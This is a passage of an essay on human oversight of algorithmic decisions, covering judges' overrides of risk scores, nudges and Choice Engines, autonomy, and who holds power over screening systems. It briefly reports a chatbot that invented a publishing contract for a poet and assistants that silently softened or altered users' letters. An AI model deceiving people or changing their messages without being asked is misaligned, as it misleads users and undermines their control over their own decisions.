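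The final decision also gives the chooser power over whoever introduced the system. In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) consider public employment services, where officials introduce an algorithm to reduce unemployment and caseworkers make the final decisions about training. If caseworkers can depart from the recommendations as often as they like, the officials have no control over what the algorithm achieves. In tests on a standard dataset, even an overseer who could change only a limited number of recommendations had a significant effect.

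As with mislabelled consultation responses, a few changes matter more if they all go in the same direction. If an algorithm recommends training for 100 women and 100 men out of 1,000 job seekers, a caseworker who may change 5 per cent of the 1,000 recommendations could take training away from 25 women and give it to 25 more men. The women's share of training places would fall from 50 to 37.5 per cent, even though the caseworker followed 95 per cent of the recommendations.

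### How judges use risk scores

Most of the detailed evidence on overrides comes from American courts. A risk score leaves all of a judge's options available, so overriding it is easier than recovering an applicant a filter has dropped.

Virginia began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. Fewer than half of the defendants recommended for an alternative to prison got one (Stevenson and Doleac 2019, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*). But defendants whose scores fell just on the low-risk side of the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just on the other side, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. People so close to the cut-off are otherwise very similar, so the recommendation is the likely cause.

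The judges were systematically more lenient toward young defendants than the tool recommended. The tool gave young people high scores because they reoffend more often, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. If the judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of going to jail or prison would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it rose by 4. The judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

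Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending, and no change in the overall imprisonment of nonviolent offenders. In the published version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that following the tool strictly would have reduced imprisonment but lengthened sentences for young people. The judges' discretion removed some, but not all, of the tool's influence. Whether this was an improvement depends partly on how one weighs less imprisonment against longer sentences for young people.

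Bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city also overrode their algorithm often, especially when it recommended detention. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary of a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, they overrode 54 per cent of recommendations to detain a defendant and 12 per cent of recommendations to release one.

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the research on AI in judicial decisions and concludes that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. This counts against the idea that people simply follow a score. It is less informative about filters, because a judge who ignores a score can still see the whole case.

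### Overriding often and overriding well

A high rate of overrides shows that people don't follow a system automatically, but not that their own decisions are better. The bail judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) are supposed to release most defendants while limiting misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. The paper compares the amount of misconduct under each judge with the amount there would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants.

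Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, and some judges were more lenient than others, so Angelova and colleagues used the more lenient judges' results to estimate what the detained defendants would have done.

In one study of judges, 90 per cent did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges would have seen less misconduct by defendants if they had decided their overrides by flipping a coin. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent.

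The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for similar defendants. A court that monitored only their override rates couldn't have told them apart. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

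*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial with a different result. A judge received recommendations from a risk assessment tool in some cases but not in others. The recommendations did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, but replacing the judge with the risk score or a large language model would have made the decisions less accurate. The two studies cover different courts and tools and define accuracy differently, so neither refutes the other. Together they suggest that an employer or a court should measure how well its own people override its system.

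Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who often overrode hiring recommendations made worse hires. They also cite research by Finkelstein and colleagues showing that doctors, when they are patients themselves, are less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they know more. So frequent disagreement can come from expertise or from overconfidence.

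People can sometimes recognise bad recommendations. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied workers who screen calls to a child-welfare hotline and decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault sometimes caused the software to display a wrong risk score. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could do this because they had the caller's account and other records to compare with the score.

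### The cost of disagreeing

Someone who follows a recommendation and turns out to be wrong can blame the software, but someone who overrides it has to defend her own judgement. The economist Alex Albright studied a change that gave bail judges algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases.

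The recommendations did not have to contain new information to have this effect. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that adding them changed the judges' decisions even though the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. Albright's interpretation is that the recommendations reduced judges' liability for mistakes. A judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice can share the blame if that person commits a crime.

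Elections have the opposite effect, making judges less willing to override an algorithm even though their right to do so stays the same. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to their usual decisions within a few weeks, and the rate of misconduct hardly changed.

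An employer can create the same pressure without intending to. If a recruiter has to write a justification whenever she rejects the system's list, but not when she accepts it, disagreeing takes her more time and leaves a record that her manager can use against her. Requiring a short explanation for a sample of all her decisions, including those that follow the system, would remove much of that difference.

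## Whether free choice and algorithmic structuring can coexist

A recruiter who never overrides her screening tool may still be choosing freely. Defenders of such tools often argue that a system can order, narrow and describe her options without taking away anything important, as long as she can refuse what it offers. They may be defending her agency, which is her capacity to achieve her aims, or her autonomy, which requires the aims and standards she acts on to be her own. A tool could increase her agency while reducing her autonomy, so showing that it preserves one doesn't necessarily show that it preserves the other.

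### Every choice has a structure

In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2016) responds to the frequent charge that nudges threaten human agency. He argues that people always exercise agency within some choice architecture, or arrangement of their options. A shop has to put some products where customers see them first, and a menu has to list its dishes in some order. People are more likely to watch television channel 2 or 3 than channel 150, even when changing channels takes almost no effort. Customs and the weather affect choices too, and Sunstein (2015) writes in *Nudging and Choice Architecture* that "Nature itself nudges". Because people have always exercised agency within some structure, structure alone does not destroy it.

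He also thinks that structure can help people act. A GPS recommends a route to a destination the driver picked, and she can ignore it without penalty. A ranked list of a hundred applications could help a recruiter in the same way.

This argument shows that a structured choice can be free, but it matters whether someone controls the structure. A steep hill affects where people walk, but it doesn't change shape according to who is coming. Although any list needs some order, a vendor can change that order overnight and keep whichever version suits it.

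Every city has a layout, but many old cities grew gradually without a planner. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), the philosopher Philipp Koralus argues that we would gain nothing by calling all of these layouts "urban planning". Sunstein defines "choice architecture" so broadly that it includes a romantic moon, which makes it harder to ask whether anyone designed a given choice.

Koralus also doubts that presentation affects every decision. For example, people tend to value an object more once they own it, but this effect weakens as they gain experience of trading. He accepts that some defaults are unavoidable, because nobody has time to consider every question. An employer can enrol staff in a pension unless they opt out, leave them out unless they opt in, or require them to choose. The third method avoids a default but takes up everyone's time.

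Sunstein doesn't defend every nudge. He agrees with the philosopher Chris Mills that a nudge threatens autonomy much less when people know about it and can easily opt out. He also discusses a survey by Hagman and colleagues of 952 people in Sweden and the United States, in which most of the Americans approved of six of the eight nudges. The exceptions were automatic registration as an organ donor and an automatic climate fee on flights. Sunstein suggests that people don't want others to exploit their inertia when a decision is morally sensitive or expensive. The survey didn't test that explanation, but it shows that people can object to particular structures without objecting to structure in general.

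The argument also applies better to ranking than to filtering. Sunstein says that anyone worried about agency should mainly oppose mandates and bans, which, unlike nudges, remove options. A ranked list of all hundred applicants is a nudge. A shortlist of five is a nudge only if the recruiter can easily open the other ninety-five files. If she can't, the filter has the same effect as a ban on hiring those applicants.

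### Systems that correct mistakes

More ambitiously, Sunstein claims that AI could improve people's choices while leaving them free to choose. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024) describes "Choice Engines", which ask someone about herself and her preferences and then recommend what to choose. A laptop buyer might ask for something under $1,200 and three pounds, with eight hours of battery life, and get a few suitable models.

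Personalised advice could avoid a common problem with general rules. Calorie labels, for example, seem to affect people with good self-control more than those who most need help. A Choice Engine could leave the first group alone. It could also correct present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs. Someone with this bias might refuse to pay an extra $800 for a car that would save her $8,000 over ten years.

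In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues that AI systems that select options could preserve autonomy and respect dignity while helping people overcome ignorance and bias. He also warns that self-interested companies could use them to exploit people, and he wants legal safeguards.

Some Choice Engines would remove options, however. In Sunstein's pension example, a moderately paternalistic one makes employees click through several warnings before they can pick a high-fee plan. A highly paternalistic one forbids every plan except the one it rates best. The argument that people remain free applies to a system that recommends a plan and shows the others on request, but not to one that forbids the others.

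Personalisation also makes a system harder to supervise. Koralus notes that if one person sees a warning label and another doesn't, they have no shared experience to complain about. Two recruiters may never discover that they got different rankings of the same applicants. Sunstein's preference for personalised advice therefore conflicts to some extent with his demand for transparency.

In Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, Brendan McCord accepts that a Choice Engine could work exactly as Sunstein hopes, but his first objection is to its standard for a good choice. The engine tries to recommend what someone would choose if she were well informed and free from bias, which requires deciding what counts as a bias. If she refuses a car that costs $800 more, she may be present-biased, or she may have a good reason to want the money now. McCord says the engine necessarily decides which. The system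 then sets the standard instead of her, so her agency grows while her autonomy shrinks. As she follows more recommendations, her preferences also come to resemble the engine's model of her, and neither she nor Sunstein's measures would detect a loss.

"Necessarily" is too strong, because the laptop buyer set the limits on price, weight and battery life herself. A system that finds laptops within those limits is applying her standard. The objection is stronger when the system infers the standard or overrules the one she gave. A recruiter whose tool applies her own written criteria is in a better position than one whose tool learned what a good candidate is from the company's existing staff.

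McCord's second objection is that judgement weakens with disuse. Sunstein reads John Stuart Mill as defending free choice because people know their own circumstances best, an advantage that AI might remove. McCord points out that Mill also compared our mental powers to muscles, which improve only with use. Someone who lets an engine pick her car, insurance and medical treatment for ten years could still refuse its advice but might no longer know when she should.

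He cites three studies as early evidence. In the first, by Bastani and colleagues, high-school students who used ChatGPT did 48 per cent better on practice work and 17 per cent worse on a later exam without it. This study is the most relevant of the three because it tests what people can do once the help stops. But the students were still learning the material, so the result concerns failure to develop a skill rather than loss of an existing one. Students who used a version of the tool that gave hints instead of answers did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI.

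In the second study, Becker and colleagues found that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools, although they thought the tools had made them faster. McCord puts the perceived gain at 24 per cent, but that was the programmers' forecast, and afterwards they estimated 20 per cent. The study used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown may be out of date. The misjudgement supports McCord's argument to some extent, since people who overrate a tool are likely to rely on it too much. But the study didn't test whether anyone had become worse at programming without AI.

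Fernandes and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI judged their own AI-assisted performance less accurately. McCord concludes that the people most immersed in AI-assisted work were the most mistaken about their independent abilities. The finding doesn't show this, because knowing about AI is different from relying on it, and the participants were judging how well they did with its help.

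*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025), a review of AI decision support, contains evidence closer to McCord's claims. Vicente and Matute had people classify medical images with help from a biased AI system. The participants made errors that matched its bias, and they still made more errors than others after the system was removed. In another study, auditors who had mostly worked with audit software were worse at audit tasks than equally experienced colleagues. The first study included only one task without AI, and the auditors in the second may have differed in other ways.

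Together, these studies make it plausible that help from AI can hold back learning and cause biases that persist after the help ends. None of them tests the prediction that years of good recommendations would make people unable to judge for themselves. Some skills can also be lost without much harm, such as mental arithmetic, which Buijsman and colleagues note many people now leave to calculators. A recruiter could likewise forget how to write search strings and lose little. But if she could no longer recognise a good candidate, her right to reject a shortlist would give her much less control over the choice.

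### Rules for relying on a system

In *AI as Mediator*, Bob Williamson (2021), a professor of machine learning, thinks that people can hand over individual decisions and remain in charge. He imagines getting drenched often enough to adopt a rule of taking an umbrella whenever the forecast puts the chance of rain above 30 per cent. Each morning he checks his phone and follows the rule. He argues that the phone hasn't taken over his decision, because he decided when he adopted the rule, and he is still responsible if he gets wet. He calls this higher-order autonomy. An explicit rule also has an advantage over a fresh guess every morning, because he can check how well it works.

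A recruiter might adopt a similar rule and interview everyone the system scores above 0.8. Relying on the system is then still her own choice, even if she never questions a score. But her rule is harder to check than Williamson's. He can see every day whether it rained, while she only learns how the people she interviewed performed. Often her employer chose the rule for her, too.

Other people can also influence what a person does under a rule he set himself. Suppose the weather website began to report 35 per cent whenever its model gave 25. Williamson would carry his umbrella more often, although he hadn't changed his rule and nobody had forced him. He might still be responsible for trusting the website, but whoever altered the forecasts would have changed what he did. Williamson could accept this, since he worries about companies that manipulate people without their knowledge and mainly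 wants to trace responsibility back to whoever commissioned a system.

Following a rule can also lead someone to act against her own values. In *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making*, Karlan describes Hallie, a hiring manager who uses a filter to reduce more than 250 applications to 15. She interviews six people and hires one who does the job well. Hallie also wants to treat all applicants fairly, and Karlan thinks the filter has probably made her break that commitment. He calls such a decision inauthentic because it conflicts with values she sincerely holds. It could still be autonomous in his narrower sense, which requires only that she chose freely and rationally.

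Whether Hallie was unfair depends on the filter. Bommasani and colleagues found a significant shortfall for Black applicants in about one in ten of the positions they could test, so "probably" may be too strong for a filter picked at random. But Hallie can't tell from her fifteen files which kind of filter she has.

Some philosophers would ask whether Hallie would endorse her reliance on the filter if she thought about it. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Gerald Dworkin describes autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them. A person can be autonomous in this sense while under outside control. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders because he knew the Sirens' song would make him steer onto the rocks. A recruiter restricts herself for a similar reason when she has software hide applicants' names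 because she doesn't trust herself to ignore them.

This test is more demanding than Williamson's. Hallie chose to use the filter, but if she would stop using it once she learned how it treats some applicants, she doesn't endorse what it does.

But endorsement may be a product of the influence. A recruiter who has used a system for years may judge it by standards that she learned from its shortlists. Her approval would then be sincere, but it would be poor evidence that the standards are her own. John Christman tries to address this problem in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). On his account, a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had she paid attention, and if nothing impaired her ability to reflect. So the recruiter should consider how she came to prefer graduates of a few universities, as well as whether she likes the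 preference.

To do that, she has to be able to find out what happened. Buijsman and colleagues propose that, at a minimum, people should be able in principle to become aware that their values have shifted. They cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which a writing assistant favoured one side of a debate about social media. Only 10 per cent of participants who already agreed with the assistant noticed its bias, compared with 30 per cent of those who didn't. This shows that people often need outside help to apply Christman's test. It doesn't show that their opinions weren't their own, because those who missed the bias might still have stood by their opinions if someone had told them about it.

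Parents and teachers shape everyone's standards, so a standard can't be foreign to a person just because it came from outside her. It seems more important whether she has other standards from which to criticise it. A recruiter who has seen only an AI system's shortlists has much less to compare its criteria with than one who sometimes reads unfiltered applications or works with colleagues who don't use the system.

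### Enough options

Filtering removes options, but people with little time can often achieve more when they have fewer. In the earlier model, a recruiter with time for only five files did better with a filter that ranked candidates as she would than with files drawn at random. Koralus criticizes nudges but agrees that too many decisions can leave people unable to act. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* also accepts that some limits on choice prevent this paralysis.

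The philosopher Joseph Raz gives a reason to think that autonomy can survive such limits. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that an autonomous person needs suitable mental abilities, independence from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options, though not every option. Raz imagines a man trapped in a pit who has enough to eat and can decide when to sleep or scratch his ear. The man has many choices, but all are trivial. Variety matters more than number, so a hundred identical houses offer less choice than a flat in town and a house in the suburbs.

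By this standard, five very different candidates could be a better range than fifty who are nearly the same. But an adequate range doesn't guarantee independence, because a vendor could offer five varied and capable candidates and still describe them in a way that manipulates the recruiter.

Raz is also concerned with whether a person has the options she needs to shape her life. A single shortlist is more likely to affect the course of an applicant's life than a recruiter's. If several employers use the same model and all reject an applicant, the filter that makes the recruiter's work manageable may leave her without an adequate range of jobs.

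Even a good range of options may not be enough if someone else has already done most of the thinking. According to the same Cosmos Institute essay, when options arrive already filtered and scored, people select from them instead of producing their own. A minister who always gets three AI-drafted policies may become good at comparing drafts, but she gets little practice at devising policies herself.

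In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) takes this worry further. Ji borrows the word "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for big decisions that may change who someone is and are hard to reverse. A person opts when she faces such a decision knowing what she is giving up. She is converted when something pushes her into a new outlook, and she drifts when small steps commit her to a path before she realises it. Ji argues that AI systems can make conversion and drift look like opting. This illusion "can arise amid abundant options", so offering more options wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

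One of Ji's examples is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poetry. Over several months, a chatbot praised his poems, promised him a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance, and told him where to meet an agent. It had made everything up. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took them by train to the company's office. The case is shocking, but we don't need a new concept to explain what was wrong, because the chatbot gave him false information.

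Ji's other example is a better test. A student chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, but AI is also changing the entry-level jobs she hopes to get. Nobody has deceived her, and she may have compared many courses, but she could still be drifting if a confident recommendation made the question seem settled before she had tried out the alternatives. Students relied on teachers, parents and league tables long before AI, and Ji agrees that such influence is unavoidable. He thinks AI is different because it can turn these slow and scattered influences into a single finished plan. This is possible, but the paper has no data on how often it happens, and an observer would find it hard to tell a student who drifted from one who decided quickly.

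The argument also applies only to rare decisions that shape a life. Hiring Dana is unlikely to change who the recruiter is. For the decisions it covers, Ji wants AI systems to disclose what they can't predict. A careers tool may estimate a student's chance of getting a job, but it can't predict whether she will value the life that comes with it. Ji also wants the advice to take account of people's circumstances, because someone with no other advisers may treat one recommendation as a complete picture of her options. If the recommended path fails, Ji thinks institutions should help people return to the alternatives they gave up.

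### Questions, warnings and separate tasks

Koralus thinks that a different kind of AI could help people decide without steering them. He calls a judgement that someone would keep after considering the relevant questions an "erotetic equilibrium". Suppose a hungry man is using a delivery app. Left alone, he would order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and careful thought wouldn't change his mind. But a large banner shows him what is popular, and he orders that instead for fear of missing out. The app has steered him away from a choice he would have stood by, even though it removed nothing from the menu.

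An assistant could instead act like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure a student has considered the main questions but lets her reach a different answer from the tutor's. For example, the assistant might ask the recruiter whether she would still prefer Dana if she didn't know where Dana had studied. Koralus wants users to control their own assistants, keep their deliberations private, and choose between competing systems and sets of questions.

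Whoever chooses the questions still has some influence. An assistant that always asked about Dana's career break and never about Eli's would probably help Eli. Koralus accepts that a tutor's own views guide which questions the tutor asks, and that a manipulator can ask questions too. Competition between systems would help, but only if users could tell good questions from slanted ones.

Yang's experiment gives some idea of how questioning differs from steering. Silent changes led some people to send letters that departed from their decisions. Assistants that openly questioned a decision made people hesitate, but led no one to send such a letter. Nobody appears to have tested a complete system of the kind Koralus describes. Such a system would also take up time, and many employers buy these tools to save time.

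When professionals use AI in their own field, Buijsman and colleagues want the system to warn them if a recommendation may be unreliable. NarxCare, an American system, estimates a patient's risk of addiction from their prescription history, which can include painkillers bought for a pet. A note that a vet had prescribed them would give the doctor a reason to doubt the estimate. Current methods of explaining AI outputs aren't enough, because studies have found that they rarely help users spot wrong answers.

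Another condition is that people and AI systems should do separate tasks where possible, because people whose main job is to correct a system tend to lose attention and practice. In a Swedish breast-screening trial, an AI system replaced the second of two radiologists, and screening became more sensitive. The radiologist and the system examined the scans independently, and either could flag one as suspicious. Under such a rule, the system can add to the cases the radiologist flags but can't remove any.

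A company could copy the rule by interviewing anyone either the recruiter or the system chooses. But the radiologist still looked at every scan, and the recruiter doesn't have time to read every application. She could read a random sample instead, which would keep her in practice and let her pick people the system had missed, though only from that sample.

Where separate tasks aren't practical, Buijsman and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the work without AI, as pilots practise without automation. They also suggest "positive friction", such as a pause that makes someone consider whether their values have changed. They say warnings and friction both still need testing. If recruiters learned to click through a pause, it would slow them down without making them reconsider.

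### Power that works through free choices

Suppose a recruiter chooses from five varied candidates without pressure, and that she has thought about the system and endorses her use of it. These conditions concern how her choice relates to her own reasons. The system's power over whom she hires depends instead on how her choice would change if the list did, as in the earlier comparison of two shortlists.

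In some cases the power even depends on her freedom to choose. The vendor described earlier, which lists its favourite applicant with four people she likes less, succeeds because she picks the one of the five she thinks best. If she picked at random, it would succeed only one time in five.

Another example is GPS, which Sunstein uses to show that structure can support agency. A navigation app might send ten thousand drivers down one street. It helps them all reach the destinations they picked, and any of them could take another road. Whoever controls the app's routes has also decided which street gets the traffic. This works because the drivers want to arrive quickly and are free to follow good advice.

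A vendor's power over a recruiter's choice doesn't by itself show that she has lost freedom, though some critics are too quick to infer this. Evidence that the vendor could change whom she hires doesn't show that she chose thoughtlessly or under pressure, or that the result was bad for her. Whether she has reason to object depends on other facts, including whether she can control the vendor's power, which is the central question in debates about domination.

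How the recruiter made her choice is therefore not enough to show that the list had no power over it. Another recruiter might have already decided to hire Dana, whatever list she was given, and would look for her if she were missing from it. This second recruiter is no freer than the one who weighs up all five candidates, and she may be less open-minded, but nobody can change whom she hires by changing the list.

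## Whether the power belongs to the system or to the people behind it

Suppose a vendor retrains its ranking model, Dana drops to sixth place, and the recruiter hires Eli instead. The vendor's engineers ran the training, but none of them had heard of Dana or could have predicted that she would drop. The employer chose the training examples. The model may have ranked her lower because employers have long preferred people from a different background, although no particular person decided that they should.

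These facts leave open all three answers mentioned earlier. The power could belong to the developers and deployers, to the system itself, or to nobody if the effect comes from a social structure that no one controls.

### When a system might hold power itself

Lazar regards a system that only applies programmed rules as a tool, so the power belongs to the people who installed it. But he thinks that a party very likely has power over someone if it can substantially affect her, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. A system could meet these conditions without being conscious or a moral agent, though some kinds of system fit them better than others.

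| System | Can it substantially affect someone? | Could it do otherwise? | Is it outside others' effective control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed scoring rule | Yes | No | No |
| A ranking model that learned its weights from data | Yes | Doubtful | Partly |
| A conversational assistant | Yes | More plausibly | Partly |

A fixed rule might give two points for each year of experience and three for a relevant degree, and reject anyone with fewer than ten points. The rule can keep Dana from getting a job, but it treats identical applications the same way until somebody edits it, so the power belongs to whoever can edit it.

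A learned model can be as rigid as the fixed rule once its training is over. In the data that Bommasani and colleagues studied, a pymetrics model always gave the same game results the same score. Such a model doesn't meet the "could do otherwise" condition if that means giving a different result for the same application. If it only means responding differently to different applications, the fixed rule meets it too. The condition needs a more exact definition to distinguish learned models from fixed rules.

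Control is also a matter of degree. Pymetrics aimed to remove bias from each model it built, yet some of the models still disadvantaged Black applicants. The company could set the threshold, retrain a model or withdraw it, so it had much more control over whether and how a model ran than over what the model did to particular applicants. Whether the model had power of its own depends on which kind of control counts as effective.

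Lazar considers assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude "pretty clear cases" of systems that exercise power over their users. An assistant can answer the same request differently each time, and its developer doesn't read each reply before the user does. In Yang's tests, models sometimes softened a message without being asked, and presumably nobody at the companies that made them had chosen to soften that particular message. But when an assistant refuses to draw a celebrity, it applies its developer's policy, which Lazar describes as using the model to govern users. So whether the power belongs to the assistant or to its developer may vary from one reply to the next.

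Anything that meets Lazar's conditions very likely has power, but he doesn't say that every holder of power must meet them all. A junior civil servant works under a minister's control but still has some power over the people whose cases she handles. Similarly, an AI assistant could have power over a user while its developer has power over both.

### People who set the parameters

In *The autonomous choice architect*, Mills and Sætra (2022) argue that people remain responsible for systems that arrange other people's choices. They imagine a restaurant manager who influences what customers order by designing the menu. If an app shows one menu until 5 p.m. and another afterwards, the manager is still responsible for both. In a third version, the company uses machine learning to give each customer a personal menu that maximises long-term profit, and nobody can explain why a particular customer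 sees a particular menu.

Mills and Sætra say that people are still involved, although a "veil of complexity" hides them. People program the system, decide where to use it and choose what it should maximise. They also decide which parts of the menu it may change and influence the data it learns from.

This shows that the people behind a system have a great deal of power. If the company told its system to minimise salt instead of maximising profit, thousands of menus would change. This is less convincing evidence that the system itself has no power. Mills and Sætra treat responsibility as a function of control, and they attribute control to whoever sets the parameters. But a manager sets a waiter's hours and bonus, and the waiter still influences what people order when he recommends the fish. Perhaps the difference is that the waiter has reasons of his own and the app doesn't, but that is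 a claim about what an agent is, and it doesn't follow from someone else having set the parameters.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, take nearly the opposite view. They propose treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. Their argument is based on how others have to behave towards these systems, and they don't claim that the systems are conscious or that the law should treat them as persons. Governments and courts came to treat companies as actors out of a practical need to regulate them, negotiate with them and hold them to account.

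By their test, an entity functions as an actor when others must organise their behaviour around it and treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and can't easily bypass or override it. They think screening systems can pass this test, and that such systems in effect make decisions even when a human formally keeps the final authority. A market doesn't pass, because its prices emerge from many people's behaviour and no single unit produces them.

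The test seems too easy, because a traffic light passes it. Drivers organise their behaviour around the light, treat red as a decision and can't override it, but the power belongs to the authority that sets the timing. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also describe the systems they have in mind as partly opaque, hard to remove, and built from information that many people supplied. Those features would exclude the traffic light, but a system can be opaque and hard to remove while somebody still controls it.

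In 2020, after the pandemic stopped school exams, the UK government used an algorithm to assign grades, and it marked down students from disadvantaged schools. After a public outcry, the government abandoned the algorithm and went back to teachers' assessments. Ministers may not have foreseen what the algorithm would do to each student, but they could reverse all of it at once.

The structural answer fits another part of Dana's story. If employers have hired from the same few universities for decades, models trained on data about their staff will tend to favour graduates of those universities, whichever vendor trains them. This can happen without anyone intending it, and replacing one recruiter or one vendor may not change it.

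Lazar reserves the word "power" for agents because he thinks other concepts can describe how structures distribute opportunities. This distinction seems sensible for shortlists. A vendor that finds a pattern in its data that affects the shortlist, and could correct it, has power over the result even though it didn't create the pattern. If nobody could correct the pattern alone, "structure" is the better description.

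### Who sets the criteria

Someone might reply that humans keep control because they set the criteria the system applies. The strength of this reply depends on which humans set those criteria.

The power belongs to the recruiter when she sets the filter's criteria herself. Suppose she requires a work permit and two years' experience with a particular programming language. She knows whom the filter will exclude, and if the list disappoints her, she can require one year instead. The filter carries out a decision she made earlier, much as Williamson's umbrella rule carried out his. Someone else could interfere only by changing the filter without her knowledge.

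Now suppose the vendor's standard settings mark people down for career breaks. A human set this criterion too, but the recruiter has no more control over it than if a machine had generated it. The reply then shows only that someone at the vendor has the power. That supports Mills and Sætra, but it doesn't show that the person making the final decision is in control.

When the criteria come from data, it can be hard to say that anyone set them. According to Bommasani and colleagues, employers influenced their pymetrics models mainly by choosing which current employees to use as examples. Suppose an employer picks fifty good salespeople who also enjoy taking risks. The model may then select risk-takers, although nobody listed risk-taking as a criterion and the employer might have objected if anyone had.

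Choosing the examples still gives the employer some power, since a different fifty people might have produced a different model. But the employer has to test the model to know what standard it has chosen. 42 of the pymetrics models served more than one company, so some employers may have been applying a standard learned from another company's staff.

A recruiter who asks a language model for "the five strongest candidates" sets even less of the standard, because the model's training determines what "strongest" means. She can recover some control by writing a detailed list of requirements, if the model follows it.

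### Why well-meant power can be objectionable

A recruiter may not know or care who controls her filter if she likes the candidates it sends her. But the philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to object to power even when nobody has misused it. Hamilton (2025) explains in *Digital Domination* that, for Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices the other is in a position to make. A slave with a kind master may never experience interference, but his master could still interfere, and the slave will probably adjust his behaviour to keep the master kind.

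*Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology* (Rubel, Castro and Pham 2021) uses the less extreme example of a woman who may vote only with her husband's permission. He gives it, so nobody stops her from voting, but she depends on his goodwill. In Pettit's terms, she is free only if interference is "robustly" absent, meaning it would be absent even if her husband were hostile.

A well-meaning vendor resembles the husband if it can change the filter whenever it likes and the recruiter can neither find out nor leave. Her situation is far less serious, because the vendor affects only her choices about hiring. It improves if the contract requires notice of changes and lets her company test the filter and leave at little expense. The vendor could still alter her lists, but it could lose the contract for doing so.

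For Pettit, interference is unjust only when it is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices. If Hamilton unknowingly takes a stranger's favourite seat on the train, he does her no injustice. A vendor whose update accidentally removes Dana hasn't wronged the recruiter in this way either. The vendor may still dominate the recruiter, though, because it could remove candidates deliberately.

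This emphasis on intention affects who can dominate. Hamilton discusses Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argue that algorithms can't be dominating agents because they have no will. They think algorithms could even reduce domination by replacing human discretion. For example, a fixed rule for approving loans would stop a loan officer from turning down someone he dislikes. But they add that a bank's customers must be able to challenge the algorithm's decisions, or it may transmit the will of the people who made it.

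Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, also treats domination as a relation between people, here between those who develop and deploy AI systems and those who use them or live with the results. Maas traces this domination to several sources: developers make decisions that affect everyone else, opaque systems make it hard to hold anyone accountable for what the systems do, and wider social structures strengthen developers and make it harder for other people to contest their decisions.

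Maas therefore doubts that explaining a system is enough. A recruiter who learns that her filter penalises career breaks still needs a way to get the rule changed. An applicant has even less control, because she usually has no contract with the vendor.

An obvious objection is that this would condemn almost any dependence on experts. A patient under anaesthetic can't supervise her surgeon and airline passengers can't overrule the pilot, but few of them would say they had lost their freedom.

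The usual republican reply is that power doesn't dominate someone who controls it. On Maas's account, a person remains free as long as any interference happens under her own control. Pettit mentions an alcoholic who may be grateful to someone for locking up the drink. Similarly, a surgeon has great power over a patient, but the patient can refuse an operation or consult another surgeon, and she can complain to a licensing body or sue if the surgeon is careless.

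This reply is weaker for a patient in a remote town with one surgeon and no working complaints procedure. A republican should probably accept that she is dominated to some extent, even if the surgeon is excellent. That isn't absurd, because she has good reason to want a second surgeon or a better regulator. But the theory also implies that many ordinary relationships involve some domination. Philosophers such as Carter and Kramer instead argue that freedom is the absence of interference. On such a view, a vendor that is very unlikely to misuse its settings reduces people's freedom very little, although it might still be a risk worth guarding against.

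### One filter for many employers

The right to leave a vendor protects a recruiter only if the next vendor uses a different algorithm. Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. This concentrates power and leaves anyone who rejects a list with less to gain by going elsewhere.

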